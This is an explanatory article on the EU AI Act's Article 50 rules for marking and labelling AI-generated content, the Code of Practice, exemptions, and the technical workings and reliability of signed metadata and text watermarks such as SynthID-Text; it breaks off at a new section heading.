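# EU rules on labelling AI-generated content and their costs for providers outside the EU

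## The transparency rules and whom they bind

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages. The Act grades AI systems by risk. It prohibits a few practices and sets heavy requirements for high-risk uses such as screening job applicants. For systems that could mislead people about what is human and what is machine-made, it mostly requires openness, under Article 50. That article has applied since 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to meet its requirement to mark output.

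People find it increasingly hard to tell machine-made text, voices and pictures from human ones. According to the *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) from the European Commission, the EU's executive body, this creates risks of impersonation, fraud, misinformation and manipulation at scale, with wider damage to democratic processes and public trust. Article 50 works by informing people. It does not ban deepfakes, which are AI-generated or altered images, audio or video that would pass for real. A label also does not legalise content that another rule prohibits. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026 and banned, from 2 December, the use of AI to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, even if the images are labelled.

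### Providers, deployers, models and systems

A company in California might train a language model, build a chatbot on it and sell subscriptions in Europe. A newspaper in Hamburg might subscribe, and its editors might use the chatbot to draft news items and make pictures for the website.

The company is the provider. The AI Act defines a provider as a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and then places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), from the law firm Osborne Clarke, reproduces this definition. "Placing on the market" means making the system available in the EU for the first time. "Putting into service" means supplying it to a deployer for first use in the EU, or starting to use one's own system there.

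The newspaper is a deployer because it uses the system under its own authority and not for personal, non-professional purposes. On the European Commission's reading, an organisation has authority over a system if it takes responsibility for the decision to use it and for how it is used, whether or not it has technical control. The editors are not deployers in their own right because they act under the newspaper's instructions, and the newspaper remains the deployer even if it gives the work to a freelancer. A social network that merely carries the newspaper's posts is not a deployer either. Nor is a reader who uses the same chatbot at home, even one who makes deepfakes for fun and posts them online. The provider's duties still apply to such personal use. In the Commission's example, someone who sends a personal Christmas card with a deepfake on it need not label it, but the provider must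 still mark it.

If the newspaper retrained the chatbot on its archive and launched the result under its own name, it would become the provider of a new system, and the Californian company would remain responsible for the original. An organisation that builds an image generator in-house and uses it to make deepfakes is both provider and deployer.

The Act also distinguishes models from systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is the product built on it, with an interface through which people can use it. Article 50 binds providers and deployers of systems. This changes little in the example, because the Californian company makes both. If it only licensed its model to a start-up in Berlin, and the start-up built and sold the chatbot, the start-up would have to mark the chatbot's output. The European Commission encourages model developers to build marking into their models so that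 firms that build on them can comply more easily, but Article 50 does not oblige them to. The Act exempts many AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but not from Article 50. The publisher of a free image generator therefore has the same marking duty as a company that charges for one, though someone who publishes only a model or another component does not have that duty.

### The duties

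The table condenses the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 50* and applies it to the chatbot and the newspaper.

| Paragraph | Who must act | Duty | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Provider | Design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious | The company builds a notice into the chatbot |
| 50(2) | Provider | Mark generated or altered audio, images, video and text in machine-readable form, so that software can detect their origin | The company adds a signal to the pictures and drafts |
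| 50(3) | Deployer | Tell people when emotion recognition or biometric categorisation is in use on them | Does not arise |
| 50(4) | Deployer | Disclose deepfakes, and also AI text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless the text has had human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it | The newspaper labels a lifelike picture of a minister, but not an article that an editor has properly checked |
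| 50(5) | Both | Give the information clearly and accessibly, at the latest at first contact | The notice and the label are visible from the start, not buried in the terms of use |

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires marking, which means adding a signal that software can read, whether or not people can see it. Labelling, required by Article 50(4), means telling people directly, in a form they can see or hear, that AI generated or manipulated the content. A newspaper that uses an AI company's system cannot treat the company's mark as its own label. In its questions and answers, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the European Commission says readers must be able to perceive the label without any special tool.

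Two firms can therefore owe different duties for the same picture, and one firm's failure does not excuse the other. The marking duty matters most for costs outside the EU, because a provider must build marking into a product that may serve users worldwide, whereas a newspaper decides about labels one publication at a time.

### The Act, the Guidelines and the Code

Companies have three texts to consult on what Article 50 of the AI Act requires, but only the Act itself is binding. It is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state, and a breach of Article 50 can lead to a fine.

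The Guidelines are the Commission's interpretation of Article 50. They run to 50 pages, most of them on definitions and borderline cases. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative reading of the Act. But the Act requires member states to take them into account when they lay down and apply penalties, so a company that departs from them is relying on a court to agree with it later.

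The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content is voluntary. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, describes the Code as a tool that adds no obligations to those in the Act. One section covers marking by providers and the other covers labelling by deployers, and a company can sign whichever applies to it. The Code does not cover the chatbot notice.

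It is less clear how much protection providers gain by signing the Code. In the Guidelines, the European Commission calls the Code a "straightforward, predictable, and legally certain" way to demonstrate compliance. But the European Union's legislators wrote in a recital to the Omnibus (one of the numbered explanations that precede the articles of an EU law) that such codes have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". A court could therefore find a provider's marks inadequate even if the provider followed the Code fully.

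Signatories to the Code do get easier supervision. Authorities will concentrate on whether a signatory has carried out the Code's measures, and may count those measures in its favour when they set a fine. Companies that don't sign must show by other means that they comply. The European Commission suggests that they compare their own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and warns them to expect more requests for information. Although the Code is voluntary, it therefore serves to some extent as a benchmark even for companies that refuse to sign it.

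Most of the best-known developers have signed the code anyway. CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, puts the total number of signatories at 190 in *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. Signatories to the section for providers include the American companies Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the French company Mistral.

### From first draft to application

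Work on the Code began in September 2025. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models and some AI systems, appointed six independent experts to write it. By the European Commission's count, more than 187 participants from industry, universities, civil society and national governments took part in three rounds of consultation. The experts published a first draft on 17 December 2025, which the law firm Cooley called expansive in *EU AI Act* (2025). In the second draft, of 5 March 2026, they cut or merged several measures and made others optional, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes second draft of Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026). They also dropped a scheme for separating AI-generated from AI-assisted content.

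The European Commission published the final Code of Practice on 10 June 2026, less than eight weeks before Article 50 began to apply (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The Commission found the Code adequate on 8 July, and the AI Board, which represents the member states, endorsed that finding a day later, according to the law firm Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026). If the Commission had found the Code inadequate, it could have imposed common rules.

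The other two texts came later. The Commission released draft Guidelines for comment on 8 May 2026 and published the final text on 20 July. The Omnibus appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, six days before Article 50 began to apply.

Those six days mattered because the Omnibus contained the only postponement. It added a paragraph to Article 111 of the Act that gave providers of generative AI systems "placed on the market before 2 August 2026" until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2). Legislators said this would let providers adapt without disrupting the market. The extension covered only marking, so the Californian company had to have its chatbot notice in place on 2 August even if its marks were not ready until December. Deployers received no extra time, so the Hamburg newspaper had to label deepfakes from 2 August even if the tool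 that made them did not yet mark its output.

A provider that launched a new system on or after 2 August had to mark its output from the first day. For companies outside the EU, new systems included those already on sale elsewhere, because the definition of "placing on the market" counts only the EU market. A chatbot sold in the United States since 2024 counted as new if it first reached European customers in September 2026.

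The wording left two points unclear. In the Guidelines, the European Commission describes the extra time as covering systems "placed on the market or put into service" before 2 August, but the Act's new paragraph mentions only systems placed on the market. Read literally, it gives no extra time to an organisation that built a generator only for its own use, and the Act prevails where the two texts conflict. The second point is how upgrades affect the extra time, since AI companies often replace the model behind a chatbot while keeping the product's name. For high-risk systems, the legislators made a similar grace period depend on the design staying unchanged. They wrote no such condition into the paragraph on marking, which suggests that an older chatbot kept its extra time after an ordinary upgrade, though a company that presented the upgrade as a new product would have had a weaker case.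 Since 2 December, both points matter only for output from the preceding four months.

Nobody has to mark or label material that they generated before 2 August 2026, except text on matters of public interest that was still unpublished on that date. If a newspaper generated an article in July and published it in August without editorial review, the article needs a label.

### The question of cost outside the EU

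The Hamburg newspaper's position is simple, but the Californian company's is harder to determine. The Act covers a company that sells its chatbot in Europe, wherever it has its offices. It is less clear how far the Act binds companies that never offer their systems in Europe but whose output is still used there. It is also unclear whether the Californian company must mark a picture that it generates for a user in Texas, who may never show it to anyone in the EU. Article 50(2) refers to "the outputs of the AI system" and does not mention where the user lives. If the company marks everything, perhaps because one version of a product is cheaper to run than two, it is an open question who bears the cost and how much of it results from the EU rules.

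## What providers must mark and make detectable

Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires the Californian company to put a machine-readable mark on its chatbot's output and to give people a way to detect that mark. The European Commission says in its Guidelines that the company must do both. A hidden pattern that only the company's own engineers can check for does not comply, even if it is very hard to remove.

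The Act lets providers choose their marking technique. One of its recitals mentions watermarks (hidden patterns in the content), metadata (information attached to a file), cryptographic proofs of origin, logs and fingerprints. Providers need not record a file's full history. The Commission wants marks to show how content came about, and tells providers not to process information about the user who created it for this purpose.

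The duty to make content detectable fits the wording of the Act less well. Article 50(5) requires the information to reach people clearly, at the latest at first exposure, but someone who scrolls past a watermarked picture sees nothing unusual. The Commission takes the information to be the detector's result, and "first exposure" to be the moment when a person who wants to check the picture opens the detector. This stretches the ordinary meaning of the words, but a stricter reading would create a worse problem. It would turn every machine-readable mark into a visible label and make the separate labelling duty in Article 50(4) largely redundant. Under the Commission's reading, people who never think to check learn nothing from the mark unless a platform detects it and displays a notice.

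Both duties cover audio, images, video and text, including three-dimensional and virtual-reality content. They also cover content that mixes human and machine work. If a video has sound, the provider must mark both the pictures and the soundtrack. The duties also apply to AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, when they produce something for people to see or hear, such as a written report. The agents' intermediate reasoning and requests to websites need no marks.

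### Four qualities and the clause that limits them

The marks and the detector must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. If the chatbot generates a lifelike picture of a minister, reliability means that the detector recognises the unaltered picture and does not mistake a genuine photograph for an AI picture. Robustness means that it still gets this right after someone has cropped or compressed the picture, or deliberately attacked the mark. Interoperability means that checking works across different companies' tools, so a journalist does not have to guess whose generator made the picture. Effectiveness, the loosest of the four, means that the marks and detector together let people tell the company's AI content from other content. The European Commission assesses the techniques in combination, so a fragile mark can pass if a more robust one supports it.

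Providers must ensure these qualities only "as far as this is technically feasible". The Act also lets them take account of the type of content, the costs of implementation and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The Commission treats feasibility as an objective matter. A provider need not use a technique that does not exist yet or cannot work in its kind of system, but a start-up's shortage of engineers does not make a technique infeasible. The state of the art is what practitioners accept as good practice, which may lag behind the newest research. Providers must keep up as it changes.

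The clause on costs gives providers less room than it seems to. The Commission accepts that a technique may cost too much for how little it helps people recognise AI content, and describes such cases. An AI system built into a car's navigation screen may use metadata alone if the output cannot leave the car. Strictly technical output inside a business may need no mark. Live scenes in a video game may also go unmarked if marking is not feasible, nobody records the scenes and the players know that AI generates them. All these cases carry little risk of deceiving anyone, and none depends on the provider's size, revenue or number of EU customers.

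The cost clause is also limited to the sentence in Article 50(2) on the four qualities. The preceding sentence, which requires providers to mark their output, has no exception for cost. Read literally, the article allows a provider facing high costs to use a weaker mark, but not to leave the mark out. The Commission's exemption for technical business output goes further and rests on the general principle of proportionality. A court could reject that exemption, so relying on it is less secure than relying on an exception written into the article.

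### The method in the Code

The European Commission's Code is much more specific than the Act. Its drafters judged that, in most cases, no single technique yet achieves all four qualities, particularly for content that can spread online. Companies that sign the Code's provider section therefore attach signed metadata, a note in the file whose cryptographic signature exposes tampering, and also embed a watermark that people cannot perceive and that is hard to separate from the content.

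The requirements for text depend on its length and the form in which the system delivers it. The Code measures length in tokens, the word fragments that language models process. Two hundred tokens are roughly 150 English words.

| What the system delivers | Signed metadata | Watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Required | Required |
| Text in a file, such as a PDF or Word document | Required | Required from 200 tokens |
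| Free-form text of 200 tokens or more | Not possible | Required |
| Free-form text under 200 tokens | Not possible | Not required |

Free-form text, such as a chatbot's reply on a screen, is a bare string of characters with nowhere to hold metadata, whereas a PDF containing the same words can hold it. The Code's definitions of free-form text and text in a file overlap. They list HTML files as an example of text in a file and website text as an example of free-form text, although a web page is an HTML file. The sensible reading is that a provider must add metadata when its system exports a file, but not when it only displays words.

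The 200-token threshold reflects current technology, and the drafters expect it to fall as methods improve. It also leaves a gap between the Code and the Guidelines. The European Commission excludes short sequences, such as single words and image captions, from Article 50(2). A 120-word chatbot reply is longer than that, so the Act's duty covers it in principle, and a provider that leaves it unmarked has to argue that marking it is not technically feasible. If reliable watermarking of 120-word texts becomes standard practice, the provider will no longer have that defence.

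Signatories must sign and time-stamp their metadata and keep the signing keys secret, except where a system runs on the user's own computer and cannot protect a key. The Code encourages but does not require them to add the names of the system and the company and the time of generation. They may replace the two layers with another technique, even a single one, if they can prove to the authorities that it performs at least as well. Until recognised benchmarks exist, they can offer documented internal tests as proof.

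Some providers might prefer to keep records of their output instead of marking it. A provider can log every text its system generates, or store a fingerprint of every picture, which is a condensed description that still matches after small changes. A detector then compares a suspect text or picture with the records. Under the European Commission's Code, signatories may use either technique only as a supplement. Signatories that keep such records must give users control over what is stored and for how long, but the Code creates no general duty to log prompts. In not accepting records alone, the Code is stricter than the Act's recital, which lists logs and fingerprints among the possible techniques. A provider that has not signed the Code could therefore argue that its records are enough, but it would have to show that they meet all four requirements. That would be difficult with a log of exact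 wording, which is of little help once someone has reworded the text.

Signatories must also make best efforts to preserve other companies' metadata marks, where their systems can recognise them under open standards. If a user uploads a picture from a rival's generator and asks for a different sky, the system should carry the rival's metadata over into the new picture. Signatories are not responsible for the accuracy of the metadata they pass on. They must also prohibit users from deliberately removing metadata marks, usually in the terms of use, with exceptions for purposes such as security audits and research. Providers of free and open-source systems need only draw users' attention to the practice in their documentation. No signatory may offer or advertise a tool whose purpose is to defeat the marks.

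### Tests without a pass mark

A signatory to the European Commission's Code must test its marks and its detector before it puts a system on the market, and regularly afterwards. To measure reliability, it runs the detector on its own marked output and on other material, in samples of different lengths, sizes and subjects, and counts the errors. To measure robustness, it repeats the test after changing the content in ordinary ways: compressing or cropping a picture, taking a screenshot, printing and scanning a page, paraphrasing a text, or translating it into another language and back. It must also test against attempts to strip the mark, or to copy it onto genuine content to make that content look AI-generated.

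Signatories to the Code must demonstrate "low error rates" and a high level of reliability as far as technology allows, but the Code sets no numerical thresholds for either. It has no numerical measure of effectiveness, only an assessment of whether people can use the detector and understand its results. Until the AI Office endorses common benchmarks, companies test against internal benchmarks and industry practice. Authorities can request the documentation and access to the tools, but without a common scale they will find it hard to determine which companies' watermarks are good enough.

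An open standard already exists for signed metadata, and signatories must use established standards of that kind from the start. Watermarks have no equivalent, and each company's detector generally finds only that company's watermark, so a person with an unlabelled picture might have to try every detector in turn. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make watermark detection interoperable, which they can do in several ways. They can adopt a standard interface that passes a query on to the right company's detector, or add a publicly readable "signpost" to the content, which software can read to find the right detector. A group of companies can also run a shared detector that other signatories may join, or a company can devise something comparable. Until then, signatories must at least publish instructions for connecting to their detectors.

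The Code's drafters allowed the later date as a concession, but the Act requires interoperable solutions from the day Article 50(2) applies, as far as feasible.

### The detection service

A signatory to the European Commission's Code must let people check whether its system produced a piece of content. It can publish a specification from which anyone can build a detector, distribute a detector as software, or run one as an online service. The Code requires availability "in the Union", so a company could apparently mark the pictures it generates for users in Texas without giving anyone there a detector.

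Checking is free, except with some providers whose system has fewer than 1,000,000 monthly users and whose detector is expensive to run. These providers may charge a reasonable fee to someone who sends an unusually large number of requests, but they may never charge authorities, news media, fact-checkers, researchers, educational institutions or civil-society organisations. The Code does not limit the count to users in the EU, so as worded, a company with two million monthly users in Brazil and a few hundred in Portugal cannot use the exception.

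A provider must let the public use its detector if the general public might see the system's output. If the system serves a closed group of professionals and safeguards keep its output from spreading, the provider may limit the detector to that group.

Watermarks are less reliable in free-form text than in other content, and a wrong or uncertain result could mislead, for instance by leading a teacher to accuse a pupil of using AI. The Code therefore lets signatories restrict text detectors to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as regulators, journalists and researchers, until better methods become standard. This restriction is understandable but hard to reconcile with the Guidelines, in which the European Commission says that providers must make detection available to the people who may encounter the content. Most readers of a chatbot's text will have no means of checking it, and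 many such texts need no visible label either. If a court ever held that the Code falls short of Article 50(2), it would probably be on this point, although the provider could again point to the limits of technical feasibility.

Checking a file can be risky for the person who checks it. For example, a journalist who uploads a leaked recording to an AI company's website gives the company a copy. The European Commission's Code requires signatories to delete submitted content as soon as the check is complete, though they may keep limited traffic logs to protect the service against attack and abuse.

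The detection result must be easy to understand and, where feasible, show whether it is based on metadata, a watermark or something else. Users can ask for a signed copy as evidence. If a company replaces its detector, the new one must still detect old marks. A company that stops offering its own detector without a replacement must hand it to the authorities. Forensic detection, which looks for traces of AI generation without relying on a mark, is optional for signatories because the drafters did not consider it mature enough.

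### What falls outside the duty

Article 50(2) does not apply "to the extent" that a system assists with standard editing or leaves the user's material substantially unaltered. Because of that wording, the exception applies to individual outputs rather than whole products, so the provider of a chatbot that writes essays and corrects spelling needs to mark only the essays. The article also exempts systems authorised by law to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crime.

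The European Commission exempts changes from marking if they do not affect the meaning, style or intent of the material, such as correcting grammar, changing a file's format or transcribing a conversation. For pictures, the exempt changes include cropping, sharpening, removing red-eye, blurring faces, deleting the background and colouring a black-and-white photograph. Summarising a text, replacing a face and imitating a particular person's voice require marks. So does removing a person or object from a picture if this changes what the picture conveys.

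Some of these distinctions will be hard to apply. A photograph's background may be the only evidence of where it was taken, and removing it can change the meaning as much as removing a person would. The Commission's general test would require a mark in that case, even though its list of examples suggests otherwise.

Other output falls outside the article because people do not read it or are unlikely to be misled by it. This includes source code and its comments, machine-to-machine messages that no person sees, recordings of sensor data, and playlists that only arrange existing songs. In film, game and advertising production, providers need to mark only the final output.

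The exemption for industrial and business applications, which the European Commission calls narrow in its questions and answers, applies only if a system meets three conditions. First, the output must be strictly technical. Second, it must be intended only for a limited, predefined group of professionals within the provider's and deployer's organisations. Third, it must not be intended for anyone outside those organisations, and there must be safeguards against foreseeable misuse. AI-generated maintenance instructions for a factory's own engineers could qualify, but not if they also appeared in a manual for customers.

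### The conflicting accounts of translation

Published accounts disagree about whether providers must mark AI translations, mainly because the European Commission changed its position. Its draft Guidelines of May 2026 listed "AI-generated translations and summaries of text" among the changes that require marking, according to Locize's *Is machine-translated content "AI-generated" under the EU AI Act?* (2026), a guide from a company that sells translation software. The law firm Covington described the draft in the same way. In the text of 20 July, the Commission moved translations to the exempt list, which also includes spellchecking, but kept the marking requirement for summaries. *AI Transparency*, a briefing on the July text by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, accordingly treats "basic translation" as standard editing, though the word "basic" is the firm's own.

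A table in *EU AI Act — Transparency Obligations for AI-Generated Content*, published by the law firm Orrick in August 2026, wrongly lists translations, blurred faces and black-and-white conversion as "not exempt". The July text exempts all three. Another row in the table correctly places blurring and black-and-white conversion outside the duty, so the mistaken row is probably left over from the draft.

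The July text was a draft. The European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) approved the content but postponed formal adoption until the other language versions were ready, and stated that the Guidelines would apply only from adoption. The web page for the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers the text in 23 languages. It still gives 20 July as the publication date and mentions no revision. Since the Commission delayed adoption for translation and has announced no change of substance, the exemption very probably stands in the adopted English text.

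The exemption from marking covers faithful translation. Locize points out that a translation that condenses the original or changes its slant may still need a mark. The exemption is open to objection because the model chooses every word of a translation and can get the meaning wrong. The Commission also does not limit the exemption to texts written by people, so someone could generate a report with one company's chatbot and translate it with another company's tool, and the second company would have no duty to mark the result. Detecting the report's origin would then depend on how well the first company's watermark survived translation.

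### Five cases

An online shop might ask an image generator for a picture of a handbag on a marble table. A provider that follows the Code must attach signed metadata and embed a watermark, and it must offer the public a detector because customers will see the picture. If the shop instead uploads its own photograph and the tool only crops it, corrects the colours and deletes the background, the editing exception applies. If the tool then places the bag on a beach, the provider should mark the image because it is a composite showing a scene that never existed.

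Suppose a consultant asks the chatbot for a 2,000-word report on the housing market. The report is well over 2,000 tokens, far above the threshold. If it appears in the chat window, it needs a watermark, and the provider may reserve the detector for verified experts. If the consultant downloads it from the chatbot as a Word document, it needs signed metadata as well. The report must be marked even if it stays inside the firm, because a housing report is not strictly technical. If the consultant had written the report and asked only for a summary, the provider would have to mark any summary of 200 tokens or more.

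A provider need not mark a one-line caption that its AI system writes for a shop's photo, such as "Green leather handbag, made by hand". The European Commission lists image captions among the outputs outside Article 50(2), and the Code does not require a watermark on such a short text. The photo still needs its own marks if AI generated it. If the system puts the caption inside the image, the caption becomes part of an image that the provider must mark.

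If an employee asks a chatbot to correct the grammar in an email, the result is exempt at any length. It is less clear whether the exemption applies if the employee asks for a friendlier tone. The Commission's general test covers changes to "meaning, style or intent", but its example of rewriting that needs a mark refers to changes of "style, structure and meaning". A friendlier email with the same message perhaps changes only the style, so it seems to need a mark under the test but not under the example. This hardly matters for a 100-word email, because the Code doesn't call for a watermark at that length, but a cautious provider would add one to a 400-word email.

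Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot for a Python script that sorts invoices. The code is exempt however long it is, and so are the comments in it. But if the chatbot also explains in ordinary sentences how the script works, the explanation is text for a person to read and needs a watermark once it reaches 200 tokens. A separate user manual would also need a watermark, plus signed metadata if the chatbot delivers it as a file. The provider may therefore have to watermark only part of a reply, though it can choose to mark the exempt part as well.

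## How the marks work and how reliable they are

The European Commission's Code combines signed metadata with watermarks because they have different weaknesses. Anyone can strip metadata from a file, often by accident, but forging it is very hard. A watermark stays in the content when someone copies it, but it gives only statistical evidence, which is often weak for text. *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (Puccetti, 2026), a study for the Commission, compares the options for text and concludes, as the Code's drafters did, that no single technique is sufficient.

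### Signed metadata

Suppose the Californian company's chatbot generates a picture of a minister as a JPEG file. The company's software writes a short record in the format of C2PA, an open standard for recording where files come from. The record labels the picture as AI-generated and may include the system's name and the time. The software then adds a hash of the picture, a short string of characters that would change if a single pixel changed, and signs the record with a private key that only the company holds. It puts the record, the signature and a certificate identifying the company into the file.

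To check the file, a journalist's tool takes the company's public key from the certificate and confirms that the signature fits the record. It then computes the hash again, compares it with the recorded one, and checks that a recognised authority issued the certificate. If someone has repainted the minister's face since the signing, the two hashes differ and the check fails. The signature no longer fits if the record itself has been rewritten. An editing program that supports the standard can avoid a hash mismatch by adding a signed record of its own changes.

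A successful check shows who signed the record and that the file has not changed since, but not that the record is true. A C2PA record does not always indicate AI use, because camera makers and photo-editing programs use the same standard for genuine photographs. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the record on files from Claude models indicates only that Claude made or processed the file, and it contains nothing about the user.

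A screenshot loses all of this because it copies only the visible pixels into a new file. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* acknowledges that converting a file to another format, or merely saving it again, can also remove the record. The loss leaves no trace, so a picture without metadata may be a photograph, an AI picture that nobody marked, or a marked one that somebody saved again.

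### Watermarks in images, audio and video

An image watermark can survive a screenshot because it is part of the image. The generator, or a program that runs after it, changes many pixel values by amounts too small to see, in a pattern that a matching detector recognises. In audio, the pattern is made of inaudible changes to the sound, and in video it runs through the frames.

Google's SynthID system watermarks images, audio, video and text. When Anthropic announced its text watermark in August 2026, OpenAI was still focusing on images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection*.

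It is easier to hide a pattern in a picture or recording than in text. A photograph contains millions of pixels, and nobody notices if one is slightly too blue, whereas a 300-word article contains only about 400 tokens, and a careful reader reads all of them. Older methods for marking text swapped synonyms or applied fixed rules after the text was finished. Puccetti left them out of the study because they consistently did worse than methods that work while the model is writing.

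### How a model picks its words

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. In an example from Anthropic, a sentence about cold weather could plausibly continue with "grey" or "overcast", but not with "sugary".

Suppose "grey" has a probability of 60% and "overcast" 40%. The software uses a random number to choose between them, and it writes "grey" six times out of ten. Even without a watermark, then, the model often writes a word other than the most probable one. Developers allow this because always choosing the most probable word tends to make text repetitive.

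To watermark text, the provider uses a secret key to influence these draws. Anyone with the key can later check whether the words fit the pattern it would have produced.

### Green lists and the arithmetic of detection

Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known early method in 2023. Before each new token, the software combines the secret key with one or more preceding tokens and uses the result to split the vocabulary at random into a green list and a red list. It then raises the probability of every green token. Red tokens remain possible, so the model can still write a red word when no other word is correct. The same word may be green in one sentence and red in the next, so a reader cannot spot the pattern by looking for words that appear unusually often.

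The detector needs the key and the rules for dividing text into tokens, but not the model itself. It rebuilds the lists for each position and counts how many tokens are green. Someone writing without the key will hit the green list only by chance. If *γ* is the share of the vocabulary on the green list, *T* the number of tokens and *G* the number of green ones, the test is:

*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

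The numerator is the number of green tokens minus the number expected by chance. The denominator is the standard deviation, which measures how far the count usually differs from that expected number by chance.

If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked 200-token text should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about seven. A text of that length with 130 green tokens has a *z* of about 4.2, which an unmarked text would reach or exceed about once in 90,000 cases. A 60-token text with 39 green tokens has the same proportion, 65%, but its *z* is only 2.3, which about one unmarked text in 100 would reach by chance.

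| Tokens | Green tokens (65%) | Expected by chance | *z* | Unmarked texts scoring this high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 39 | 30 | 2.3 | 1 in 100 |
| 100 | 65 | 50 | 3.0 | 1 in 740 |
| 200 | 130 | 100 | 4.2 | 1 in 90,000 |
| 400 | 260 | 200 | 6.0 | 1 in a billion |

The score grows with the square root of the text's length, so doubling the score requires a text four times as long. Detectors often use a threshold of 4. A text that is 65% green reaches this threshold at about 180 tokens, but one that is 60% green needs 400. This is the statistical reason for a minimum length such as the Code's 200 tokens.

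Puccetti gives an example with two continuations of an encyclopedia entry about a turtle. The ordinary continuation had 51 green tokens out of 91, for a *z* of 1.15. The watermarked one had 72 out of 100, for a *z* of 4.4, which crossed the threshold.

"One in 90,000" is the chance that an unmarked text would score so high. People easily mistake it for the chance that a particular high-scoring text is unmarked, which also depends on how many marked and unmarked texts are in circulation. The formula assumes that each token is an independent trial, but real writing repeats phrases.

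### The tournament behind Claude's watermark

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, the text branch of Google's system. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, described it in the journal *Nature* after Google had begun using it in its Gemini chatbot. It selects each token by a knockout tournament:

1. The software combines the last four tokens with the secret key to produce a seed, a number that looks random but that anyone with the key can recompute.
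2. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1 for each round of the tournament. The scores have nothing to do with the tokens' meaning.
3. In a tournament of three rounds, the software draws eight candidates according to the model's ordinary probabilities. A likely word may appear several times among them.
4. The candidates meet in pairs. The one with the higher score for that round wins, and chance settles a tie. Eight candidates become four, then two, then one, which is the next token.

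Dathathri and colleagues mostly used 30 rounds. Drawing the candidates one by one would then take more than a billion draws per token, but software can instead calculate each token's probability of winning directly. The detector recomputes each token's score for every round and averages the scores. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text and should be higher for marked text.

A green list changes how often the model uses each word. If the software multiplies the odds of green words by seven, a word that would appear 1% of the time against one common alternative appears about 2% of the time on average, because it gains more when only it is green than it loses when only it is red. SynthID-Text avoids this when each match has only two candidates.

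The weather sentence shows why. In a one-round tournament, the software draws two candidates. Both are "grey" in 36% of cases, both are "overcast" in 16%, and they differ in the remaining 48%. When they differ, each word wins half the time because the scores are random. "Grey" therefore wins 36% plus 24% of the time, or 60%, as it would without the tournament. The same holds in every further round. With three candidates per match, the share of "grey" would drop to 58.8%. Dathathri and colleagues call the two-candidate version non-distortionary and offer versions with more candidates for providers that want a stronger signal and accept some loss of quality.

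The watermark leaves the output distribution unchanged only on average over all possible seeds. For a given context and key, the probabilities shift. If "grey" scores 1 and "overcast" 0, the probability of "grey" rises to 84%, and with the scores reversed it falls to 36%. These shifts cancel out over many contexts, but they would add up if the same four tokens kept recurring, and could then trap the model in a loop. The software therefore skips the watermark when a four-token context has already occurred in the same response. Some effect remains across responses, so if many people ask the same question, the answers resemble each other slightly more than they would without the watermark.

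Anthropic says that its watermark changes only the source of randomness, which fits the two-candidate version. It compares this to playing Monopoly with the digits of pi instead of dice. The players notice no difference, but someone who knows pi could later work out from the moves where the numbers came from. However, Anthropic has not published its settings, and *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) points out that outsiders cannot determine them.

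### Code, facts and other predictable text

The tournament can leave a trace only where the candidates differ. If two words are equally likely, the two candidates differ half the time, and the winner's average score in that round rises from 0.5 to 0.625. If one word has a probability of 99%, the candidates differ in only 2% of cases and the average rises to just 0.505, which leaves the detector almost nothing to measure.

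In factual writing, often only one word is correct. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", for example, the next word must be "Mathematica". Computer code is even stricter, because one wrong symbol can stop a program from running. Anthropic says it does not apply the watermark where the text requires an exact term, and that code therefore carries less of it, mostly in places such as comments.

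Nemecek and colleagues measured the effect with the public version of SynthID-Text and two freely downloadable models, Google's Gemma-2-9B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. They scored detection on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of marked and unmarked text. The scores were 0.78 and 0.82 for prose, and 0.55 and 0.57 for code. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark. The programs were also short, and on Gemma fewer than 1% reached 200 tokens. *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?* (2025) tested watermarks added by having a model rewrite an existing text. These methods also worked well on books and encyclopedia articles but poorly on code.

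The Commission's Guidelines exempt source code and its comments from marking, so Nemecek and colleagues go too far in treating the weak signal in code as a possible failure to meet Article 50. A weak signal is a more serious problem in factual prose, which is not exempt, and the problem may grow. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to concentrate probability on fewer possible next words, which leaves less room for a watermark, and that training on human feedback can narrow the range further.

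### The evidence on quality

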